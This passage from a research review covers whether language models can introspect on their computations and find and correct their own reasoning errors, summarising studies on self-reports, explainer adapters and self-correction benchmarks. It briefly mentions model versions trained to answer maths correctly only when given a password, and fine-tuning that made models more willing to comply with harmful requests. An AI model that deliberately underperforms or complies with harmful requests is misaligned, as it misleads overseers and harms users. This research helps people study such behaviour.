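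An explanation written after the answer would also depend on attention to carry the earlier contents forward. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 1% of the attention components in the workspace layers are especially good at passing word directions between positions. Disabling them reduced correct reports of an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen components did not reduce these reports.

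It is unclear whether models use this route when asked how they reached an answer. One could test this directly by replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations so that it answers 6, stopping the intervention, and then asking which animal's legs it had counted. Since the question describes an animal that spins webs, a model that said "ant" would be drawing on its earlier activations, while one that said "spider" would probably be reconstructing its reasoning from the text.

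## Can models be trained to describe their own computation?

Ordinary training doesn't directly reward a language model for describing itself correctly, but developers can add that reward. They need checkable facts about the model, some for training and others for testing. The main risk is that the model learns only which answers are usually correct. For example, a model trained on many true statements that it prefers large apartments to small ones may give that answer whenever anyone asks, and usually be right, without the answer depending on how it chooses. A convincing test therefore uses facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge or from the training examples.

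### Random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such facts by giving models random preferences. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each character had a random weight *w* between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chose the option with the higher score:

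score = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> × (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − min<sub>*i*</sub>) ÷ (max<sub>*i*</sub> − min<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the option's value on attribute *i*, and min and max are the ends of that attribute's range.

Suppose Macbeth compares condos on only two attributes. His weight is −100 for ceiling height, which ranges from 8 to 12 feet, and 40 for floor area, which ranges from 500 to 1,500 square feet. With each attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a condo with 9-foot ceilings and 700 square feet scores −100 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.2 = −17. One with 11-foot ceilings and 1,300 square feet scores −100 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.8 = −43. Macbeth chooses the smaller condo with lower ceilings, although most people would probably prefer the other one. The training data included 50 choices for each character but not the weights.

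Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and calculated which weights best explained them. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. In the example, an accurate model would report about −100 for ceiling height and 40 for floor area. It couldn't infer these weights from its choices, because the choices weren't in the conversation.

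The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers asked the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense therefore accounts for little of the accuracy.

Next, the researchers trained the models to report these weights by giving them the correct ones for half of the characters. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Because the weights were random, Macbeth's give no clue to Thor's, so the models hadn't simply memorised what such reports usually contain.

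The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences had not been trained into the models. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can use common sense both to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to describe what he wants in a cereal.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices might have produced two separate tendencies, one to choose low ceilings and another to say that low ceilings matter. The statement would then be accurate without depending on the process that makes the choice.

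### Could another model do as well?

Another test of self-knowledge is whether a different model can predict the same facts. Plunkett and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind by Binder and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned models to predict their own responses to a prompt without producing them. Each model predicted its own outputs better than other models could, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of privileged access.

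Binder and colleagues concede that a model could pass this test by simulating itself. If asked whether its answer to a sum would be even, the model could work out the answer internally and check the last digit. It would need access to the result of its computation, but not to the steps that produced it.

The choice of the other model also matters. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) summarises a negative result by Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), who tested what models know about their own knowledge of language. Each model's reports fit its own behaviour best, but similarity between models explained most of this advantage. So when a model describes its own behaviour better than an unrelated model does, this is weak evidence of privileged access, because a similar model might describe it just as well.

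### Reports that improve without training

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside models to find out whether their reports and choices have a common cause. They repeated the experiment with random preferences on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a network that otherwise stays the same.

Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the 32-billion-parameter model began to report its new preferences accurately. The 4-billion and 8-billion models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their preferences. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation.

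In the largest model, accurate reporting came well after good choices. The researchers compared two copies saved at different points in training:

| | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of choices with the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of reports with the weights behind the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Choices improved slightly between the two checkpoints and reports improved enormously, although the training data contained no reports at all.

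To see what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive layers and watched when choices and reports deteriorated. In the later copy, both deteriorated five or six layers earlier. The researchers suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference early enough for later layers to put it into words.

An experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model supports this. The model's reports were inaccurate when the researchers trained adapters on all 40 layers, but became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers never had this effect, so the improvement didn't come just from training fewer weights. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, accurate reporting was also associated with earlier storage, but the reporting didn't lag behind good choices.

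The early copy of Qwen may have had more information about its preferences than its reports showed. When Atkinson and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before reporting, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, though they ran this test only once. Writing out the reasoning might have helped by feeding results from late layers back into the first layers, or by letting the model simulate a few choices and infer its preferences from them.

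### Telling accurate reporters apart from the inside

If a report is grounded in a preference, the weights that shape the choice should also shape the report. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with 32 pairs of models. In each pair, one model started from the early copy and the other from the late copy, and both learned the preferences of the same new character. Both chose well, but the model from the early copy had a report accuracy below 0.3, while the model from the late copy had one above 0.9.

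For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the newly trained adapter contributed to its choices, which gave a list of numbers *a*. They made a second list, *b*, for its reports, and compared the two:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In accurate reporters, layer 38 mattered most for both tasks. In inaccurate reporters, layer 38 mattered most for reports, but layer 49 mattered most for choices.

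These scores only estimate causes, so the researchers also intervened on the adapter. They kept its most important weights for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence against the idea that training had produced unrelated tendencies to make a choice and to describe it.

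However, every accurate model in this comparison started from the late copy and every inaccurate one from the early copy, so the similarity score could partly reflect some other difference between the copies. Atkinson and colleagues also tested the relationship within the early copy, whose reports were more accurate for some characters than for others. Similarity and accuracy correlated there at only 0.197, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

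The scores of the two groups also overlap, so the method can't reliably classify an individual model. Some models that reported accurately had low scores. They may have been what the researchers call correct confabulators, whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe.

### One adapter for many models

Developers can train a component specifically to produce accurate reports, rather than waiting for them to emerge. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses many versions of one model, each with a different known behaviour, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers train a single adapter on all of these versions, so that adding it to any of them makes that version describe its own behaviour. They then test the adapter on versions left out of its training, and a judge model scores each description from 1 to 10.

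This design makes it hard to succeed with a stock explanation. If the adapter and the question stay the same, any systematic match between descriptions and behaviours must come from the model's other weights. A match would still be less impressive if the new behaviours closely resembled the old ones, because the adapter would only have to recognise a familiar type of behaviour.

### Questions about activations

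Preferences are lasting tendencies in a model's weights, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also trained models to answer questions about activations. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to give explanations and left the model it described unchanged, so "self-explanation" here means explanation by a copy that started with the same weights. They used three tasks, each with its own source of correct answers.

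In the first task, the explainer must describe the kind of text that activates a feature. The researchers insert the feature's direction into the explainer's input as if it were a word. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" activate the feature, a good answer is "city names". The correct answers are labels that a language model wrote after seeing examples of text that activates each feature.

The second task is to predict the effect of changing a model's activations. The model reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to say whether the model's output changes, and to what. The researchers find the correct answer by running the model with the replaced activations.

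The third task resembles the hint trials used to test chains of thought. The explainer receives a multiple-choice question with a hint and has to predict what the model would answer if the hint were removed. The researchers check the prediction by giving the model the question without the hint.

For the second and third tasks, Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, both on themselves and on each other. The figures below are the percentages of answers that were completely correct:

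| Model and task | Explained by a trained copy of itself | Explained by the other model after training | Explained by itself without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, changed activations | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama, changed activations | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen, removed hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama, removed hint | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

In every row, the model's own copy did best. If one model had been better at explaining, it would have done best for both targets. Training also made a large difference. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on about two thirds of the test questions, but without training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

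The results for features are less clear. Out of a possible 100 from the judge model, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features and Qwen scored 70.3. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, scored 77.0, and the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. The differences among the three Llama models were not statistically significant.

If related models can describe a model at least as well as it describes itself, it doesn't have privileged access in the usual sense, although Li and colleagues count this as privileged access. Their explanation of the result is more convincing: the more closely an explainer's activations resemble the other model's, the better it can read an inserted feature. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when they gave it a layer already trained to translate the smaller model's activations into its own.

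### What the explainers rely on

A trained explainer might still have learned only to repeat typical explanations. For features, Li and colleagues compared the explainer with a lookup that finds the most similar feature in the training data and copies its label. The explainer scored 76.2 and the lookup 58.5, so the explainer had learned something more general than a list of labels.

Poor labels accounted for some of the explainer's apparent mistakes. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest score and attributed 43.5% of them to this problem. One label described a feature as concerning computational processes, but the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". The explainer had correctly described it as marking contrasts.

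To predict the effects of changed activations, Li and colleagues trained another explainer without showing it the activation they would insert. Accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9% for Qwen and from 48.6% to 45.2% for Llama. Most of the accuracy must therefore have come from the rest of the prompt, which gave the sentence, the possible answers and the place where the change would occur.

Even without the activation, Qwen predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did with the activation. Qwen may have learned which answers it tends to give, or how it usually responds to changes at a particular place. That is more information about Qwen than a stock explanation provides, but it is only weak evidence that the model was reading the activation in question.

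The hint task provides better evidence against stock explanations, because Llama could learn the usual effects of hints as easily as Qwen could, yet it predicted Qwen's answers much less accurately. However, the prompt includes the question, so Qwen could simulate answering it without the hint. This would help someone who wants to know whether the hint mattered, but it doesn't require Qwen to inspect how it reached its first answer.

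### When behaviour changes and the labels do not

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so that the training examples describe an older version of the model. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used this mismatch to distinguish between a model imitating its training examples and a model describing itself.

Suppose that Qwen3 8B answers A when a hint favours A, and B without the hint. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. Then, during training, the model begins to answer B even with the hint. A model that imitates the old explanations will still predict a change, while one that describes its current behaviour will predict that the answer would stay B.

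The researchers trained Qwen on explanations of its original behaviour while discouraging large changes in that behaviour:

loss = error on the explanations + *λ* × departure from the original answers

A larger *λ* keeps the model's answers closer to the original model's. The model's behaviour still shifted somewhat with *λ* at 1. On new questions where the old and new explanations differed, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time, although none of its training examples described that behaviour.

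The same happened on two other tasks. In one, the model judged people's conduct in posts from a Reddit forum and had to explain whether telling the story in the first or third person would change its judgement. In the other, it had to explain whether a user's stated role affected its refusal of a request. Where the old and new explanations differed, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 82% of the time on the first task and 63% on the second. With *λ* at 0, behaviour shifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better.

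Guo and colleagues tested whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's answers and explanations. The copy explained the changed model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time. This was no better than the changed model's score on the original explanations, and worse than the changed model's score on its own behaviour. This is a stronger comparison than one between Qwen and Llama, because both models started from the same weights and the copy was trained on the changed model's output.

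The researchers also tested whether Qwen could explain arbitrary behaviour. They trained it to give particular answers to nonsense questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen", but gave it explanations only for ordinary questions. It was then 90.5% accurate at explaining how hints affected its nonsense answers, and 79.8% accurate on new nonsense questions that had appeared nowhere in its training. A version without the nonsense training did no better than chance at explaining the trained model. General knowledge about crystals or typical explanations is very unlikely to have produced these results.

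The training explanations don't have to come from the model being trained. Guo and colleagues replaced all of Qwen's explanations with Llama's, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. The trained Qwen still explained its own current behaviour better than it explained Llama's behaviour or its own original behaviour, although its accuracy on its current behaviour fell from 88% to 69%. Developers might therefore be able to reuse explanations across similar models, with some loss of accuracy.

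The researchers copied activations from one prompt to another and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. Changes that affected one tended to affect the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with *λ* at 0 and 0.20 in the original Qwen. This suggests that the trained model reuses the computation behind its answers when it explains them.

However, that correlation is for the answer with the hint, while the explanation has to state the answer without it. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test on the answer without the hint, they found a relationship when they copied activations in one direction but not the other.

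Researchers also don't fully understand when training makes a model's explanations follow its current behaviour. In one experiment, this happened only if at least about 70% of the training labels agreed with that behaviour, which suggested that the labels must stay close to what the model does. But when the researchers trained the model in larger steps, its behaviour moved much further from the labels and the effect grew stronger.

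Even when it works, this training produces only limited self-description. A model may correctly predict that it would answer B without a hint, yet be unable to describe how it would arrive at B. To train a model to give a fuller explanation, researchers would need examples that identify the intermediate steps, and they would first have to find those steps by some other method.

### Training a model to notice interference

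Training works much better when a model only has to detect an injected concept. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports fine-tuning seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect vectors added to their activations. The best model detected concepts it had not seen in training 95.5% of the time, with no false alarms on trials without an injection. Without such training, Gemma 3 27B detected about 39% in Macar and colleagues' experiments, although the two procedures differ.

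The models' success on new concepts rules out simple memorisation, but they had not learned to notice every kind of interference. When the researchers made vectors by other methods, detection depended closely on how similar those vectors were to the ones used in training. The fine-tuning seems to turn many different injections towards one shared direction in the activations, which the model then reports as an injection.

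Detecting interference also didn't help the models resist it. On factual questions, injected vectors influenced the models 4 to 25 percentage points more after training than before. The trained models were also 22 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests without any injection. *Steering Awareness* therefore treats resistance as a separate goal that may need its own training.

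Developers may care more about whether a model admits its mistakes than about whether it can describe its activations. Guo and colleagues cite Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, who train models to confess their shortcomings. A model can confess correctly without access to its activations, but it has to find the fault first.

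## Can a model find the errors in its own reasoning?

Suppose a user tells a model that Jane has 5 apples and picks 8 more, and the model writes "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Dealing with this error could involve four abilities. The model could detect that the answer is wrong without identifying why. It could locate the error in the sum rather than in the sentence after it. It could explain that 5 plus 8 is 13. And it could correct the solution by changing both 16s to 13.

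A model can have some of the abilities to sense, locate and state its errors without having the others. It may doubt an answer only because the problem looks hard, or point to the right step and give a wrong reason. It may also correct an answer without finding the error, by solving the problem again from scratch. Whether such revision improves answers overall is a separate question from whether the model can find its errors.

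### Rejecting an answer without saying why

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise answers, mainly summaries. In one example, a model describes the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the story takes place in a video game. People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

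The researchers also tested whether a model can describe every flaw it can detect. They trained each model jointly to write answers, judge whether an answer has a flaw, and write critiques. They compared these three abilities by the quality of the answers each one produces. For writing answers, they measured the average quality of a single answer. For judging, the model writes two answers and keeps the one its own yes-or-no judgement favours. For critiquing, the model writes two answers and a critique of each, people or a program decide which critiques are valid, and the answer with the less serious flaw is kept.

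If choosing answers by a model's yes-or-no judgements works better than choosing them by its critiques, the model can apparently tell that an answer is bad without being able to say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues found that judgements worked better for summaries and for 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as the models became more capable. Critiques worked better on six-digit addition and a reading test.

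Both results depend partly on factors other than what a model can put into words. Saunders and colleagues note that the judgement might rely on writing style, if some of the people who wrote the training summaries made more mistakes than others. Critiques have an advantage because a person or program throws out the invalid ones, which doesn't happen with yes-or-no judgements, so a wrong guess at a fault doesn't count against the model.

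### Locating the first wrong step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can locate errors, separately from whether they can correct them, in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one chain, PaLM 2 had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. The first three steps were correct, but the fourth left out "hypochlorite". The model being tested had to identify the step with the first mistake, in this case step 4, or answer that there was no mistake.

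People without special expertise almost always agreed on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models, located them correctly only 52.87% of the time. Repairing the mistakes was less of a problem. When PaLM 2 was told which step was wrong and continued from there, it corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with between 5% and 22% when the step was chosen at random.

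Reasoning models do much better on the same test, as von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* The table compares their results for OpenAI's o3 with two sets of results for GPT-4:

| Task | GPT-4, naming the step at once | GPT-4, best of three prompts | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
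| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Closing brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 88.7% |

The first column, which von Recum and colleagues use for comparison, understates how well GPT-4 did. The second column comes from Tyen and colleagues, who also had GPT-4 judge each step separately, with or without writing out a check. Writing out checks raised its score on swapped objects to 90.7%, but with them it scored only 10.3% on logical deduction. One likely reason for the low score is that checking every step gives a model more chances to reject a correct one. On arithmetic and brackets, o3 scored much higher than even GPT-4's best results.

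These tasks are easy for current models, so *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used mathematical olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking every step. The researchers averaged each checker's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, so a checker that approved everything would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 89.7% at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but 70.6% at identifying the first error. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 78.2% and 53.5%. Weaker models approved nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B's scores imply that it located the first error in about 1% of the flawed solutions.

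Locating errors is harder still when an AI agent has worked through a long task, such as fixing a fault in a large program. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six recent models could find the first mistake in such runs. On software tasks, their success ranged from 7.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 26.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On tasks that involve operating a computer, GPT-5.5 did best, at 32.3%. Longer runs made it harder for models to locate the mistake, but not to notice that something had gone wrong.

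The same models were much better at recognising that a run contained a mistake than at locating it. The best scores were 69.9% on software tasks and 88.2% on computer tasks. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of flawed runs that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct, so they are only loosely comparable with the scores for locating mistakes. If four fifths of the runs contained a mistake, a checker that flagged every run would get an F1 score of 89% without detecting anything.

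Models are also worse at explaining what is right or wrong about a step than at judging whether a proof is correct. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses proofs in which each step rewrites part of an expression according to an equation. GPT-5.2 scored 0.97 out of 1 when it only had to judge whether a proof was correct. Its score fell to 0.82 when it had to show which part of the expression each equation changed, where that part was and what replaced it. On the hardest level, which includes diagnosing flawed steps, it scored 0.75. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.98, 0.76 and 0.74 on the same three tasks.

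A checker can also find more errors by being stricter. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs, while a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted 251. But GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because its standard was too strict, while the smaller model rejected only 17. GPT-5.5 was still the better checker, with 207 mistakes in total against 268, but its lead was smaller than the results on invalid proofs alone suggest.

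### When the error is in the model's own reply

Most of these tests present the reasoning as a document to check, often one that another model wrote. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether it matters where the error appears, by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and letting the model continue. In the simplest example, the model corrects a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but if the same sentence is already in its own reply, it ends its turn without correcting it.

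Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that developers had not trained to reason at length. At that rate, a model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in users' messages would correct only about 28 of the same errors in its own replies. It must know how to correct the other 52, because it does so when the user makes the mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

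Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely contains corrections, since people who write example replies for fine-tuning leave out their false starts. He counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in several training datasets. The median example contained none in the ordinary datasets, compared with 30 and 170 in two collections of text by reasoning models.

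To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The blind spot shrank on mathematical problems even though over 98% of the examples came from other subjects, so the model had apparently learned to reconsider rather than gained mathematical knowledge.

The blind spot doesn't show that models are reluctant to criticise themselves, because a model responds to an error in the user's message in a new turn but has to correct an error in its own reply partway through that reply. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of the new turn from the effect of whose error it is. The figures for "Wait" also come from datasets in which every example contains an error, so a model that reconsidered every answer would do well on them even if it couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

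Tsui planted those errors, and the results were different when he tested mistakes that models had made themselves. He took mistakes the models had left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving a model's own mistake into the user's message therefore helps in some cases, but the model still misses most of them. In those cases, it may not know enough to recognize the mistake, wherever it appears.

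Reasoning models have little or no blind spot in Tsui's test, and von Recum and colleagues found something similar. They added a wrong step to correct chains of thought from nine open-weight reasoning models and let each model continue eight times. Usually, most of the continuations still reached the right answer. By contrast, the older model that Lanham and colleagues tested carried a planted mistake about television owners through to its answer. Phrases such as "let me check" seemed to help the reasoning models, because performance fell when von Recum and colleagues reworded the chains to remove such expressions of doubt. However, they used only problems that all nine models could solve, so a model could have recovered by solving the problem again without recognising the wrong step.

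### Signs of correctness in the activations

A model's activations may contain information about an error that the model doesn't mention. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for this information in open-weight reasoning models. They split long chains of thought at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and had another model extract each part's answer and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict the mark from the last layer's activations at the end of each part.

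For an 8-billion-parameter model working on competition mathematics, the probe scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On logic questions, the figure was 67%. The scores also worked fairly well as probabilities. If the probe gave a group of answers an 80% chance of being right, the share that were actually right was usually within about 10 percentage points of 80%.

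The model didn't make full use of this information. When the researchers stopped it as soon as the probe's confidence was high enough, its accuracy stayed at 88.6% and it wrote 19% less text. Boppana and colleagues found the same kind of waste when they used probes to predict final answers. The signal was much weaker in a version of the model that hadn't been trained on long reasoning, so such training may strengthen it.

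The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. Zhang and colleagues pooled answers to different questions, so the probe could do well partly by recognising easy questions, which models usually get right. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two answers to the same question. The signal is also not general, since a probe trained on school mathematics problems scored only 56% on the logic questions.

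A probe also doesn't reveal how a model checks a particular step. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, traced this in four small models of up to 3.8 billion parameters, using arithmetic word problems. They paired solutions in which only one number was wrong, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," with matching correct solutions. To identify the connections that the model's verdict depends on, they estimated how the verdict would change if they moved activations from one version to the other.

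The model's verdict depended heavily on what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, attention components in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits in the sum with those in the final answer. If the sum gives 13 and the answer is 16, the mismatch reveals the error. But if both numbers are 16, the model tends to call the solution valid.

Qwen2.5 1.5B judged both versions of a problem correctly about 60% of the time when one number was wrong, but only 12.4% of the time when both numbers were wrong in the same way. Yet when it had to complete the sum itself, it gave the right result every time, as did the other three models. It could work out that 5 + 8 is 13, but it didn't use that result to check the 16 in the solution.

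The reason seems to be timing, since a probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. The researchers took the activations from layer 22, where the model had worked out the sum, and added them to layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on the matching errors rose by around 81 percentage points, with little loss on the other errors. This is good evidence that the model missed the matching errors because it didn't yet have the sum when it compared the digits, at least for sums of two single-digit numbers in models of this size.

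Writing "5 + 8 = 13" before giving a verdict could have the same effect, because the early layers could then compare the written 13 with the 16. This may be one reason models that reason at length are better at finding errors.

### When checking is easier than solving

Checking Jane's sum takes about as much work as solving it, because the obvious way to check is to add the numbers again. In the 3-SAT puzzles that Saunders and colleagues used, checking is far easier than solving. The solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. One condition might be that *g* is true, *f* is false or *d* is true. Nine variables have 512 possible combinations, but a checker can reject a proposed solution by finding one condition that fails. The example condition fails when *g* is false, *f* is true and *d* is false.

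Even so, the models' yes-or-no judgements on 3-SAT were better than their critiques. A model can be bad at naming the fault in an answer even when the task is easy to check in principle. At the other extreme, Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, which is hard to check because evaluating it would require answering economic questions that may be no easier than writing the plan.

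Omissions are especially hard for a checker to find. If a proof covers three cases when there are four, every sentence in it may be true, so the checker has to think of the fourth case itself. A model that didn't think of that case while writing the proof may not think of it while checking either.

A model can catch its own slips more easily than its misconceptions. Suppose it gets 20 out of 100 problems wrong, 5 because of slips and 15 because it misunderstands a rule. It might catch all 5 slips on a second look, since it usually gets such steps right. But it will tend to approve the other 15, because it checks them against the same mistaken rule. This would fit Tsui's finding that models missed most of the errors they had made themselves, even when he attributed those errors to the user.

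Having a different model check the reasoning helps only if the two models have different misconceptions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a problem on which GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all overlooked the possible permutations of D, E, C and F. If one of these models had checked another's solution, it might well have missed the same omission.

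## Does revision without outside feedback improve answers?

Revision can improve a model's accuracy even if the model misses many of its own errors, as long as it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. The usual procedure is a loop in which the model answers a question, critiques its answer, and answers again with the critique in its context. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the same model performs every step without feedback from a tool, answer key or person on whether its answer was wrong.

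*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is an early version that later studies often use for comparison. It requires no training and uses three prompts to have one model write an answer, critique it and revise it. The model repeats the critique and revision until it meets a stopping condition. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, the model criticizes its first reply for giving no information about the game, and it then writes a more engaging one.

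### How many errors must revision fix?

Suppose a model's first answers are right on a share *A* of the questions. Revision then makes a share *f* of the wrong answers right (the fix rate) and a share *h* of the right answers wrong (the harm rate). The right answers after revision are those that survived plus those that the model repaired:

accuracy after revision = *A*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *A*)*f*

This is higher than *A* only if (1 − *A*)*f* is greater than *Ah*, which means

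*f* > *hA* ÷ (1 − *A*)

If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and revision makes 5% of those right answers wrong (a harm rate of 5%), it loses 4 right answers. To raise its score, it must fix more than 20% of its 20 wrong answers. If it gets 95 right, the same harm rate loses 4.75 right answers on average, so it must fix more than 95% of its 5 wrong answers.

A model that changed its answers to yes-or-no questions at random would be as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, so it would lose accuracy if it started above 50%. A model that is right 80% of the time becomes more accurate only if it is more than four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as likely.

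Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, divide self-correction in the same way. Their confidence level is the share of right answers that survive revision, 1 − *h*, and their critique score is *f*. They tested 11 models, mostly by asking the question again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, even though Llama spoiled 8.3% of its right answers and GPT-4 Turbo only 3.2%. To offset the answers it spoiled, Llama needed to fix about 20% of its errors, and it fixed 44.9%. GPT-4 Turbo needed to fix about 47% of its errors but fixed 23.9%.

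Changing the wording of the request usually moves the fix rate and the harm rate in the same direction. Averaged over three datasets, Llama 3 8B had a fix rate of 29.3% and a harm rate of 9.1% with the plain request. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered them to 14.6% and 3.8%, and one that encouraged criticism raised them to 48.7% and 32.2%. The critical prompt mostly made the model change more answers, without making it better at choosing which ones to change.

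### The case against the early results

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported in *Beyond Output Critique* that *Self-Refine* had an average gain of 20% across its tasks, with only modest gains in mathematics. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that several early studies had overstated what models could do alone.

Some of those studies used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the model was already right, they didn't let it revise. This sets the harm rate to zero, so revision can only help. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without that protection, on GSM8K, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and on questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). The figures are percentages of right answers:

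| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, with an answer key to stop at | Revised twice, without an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

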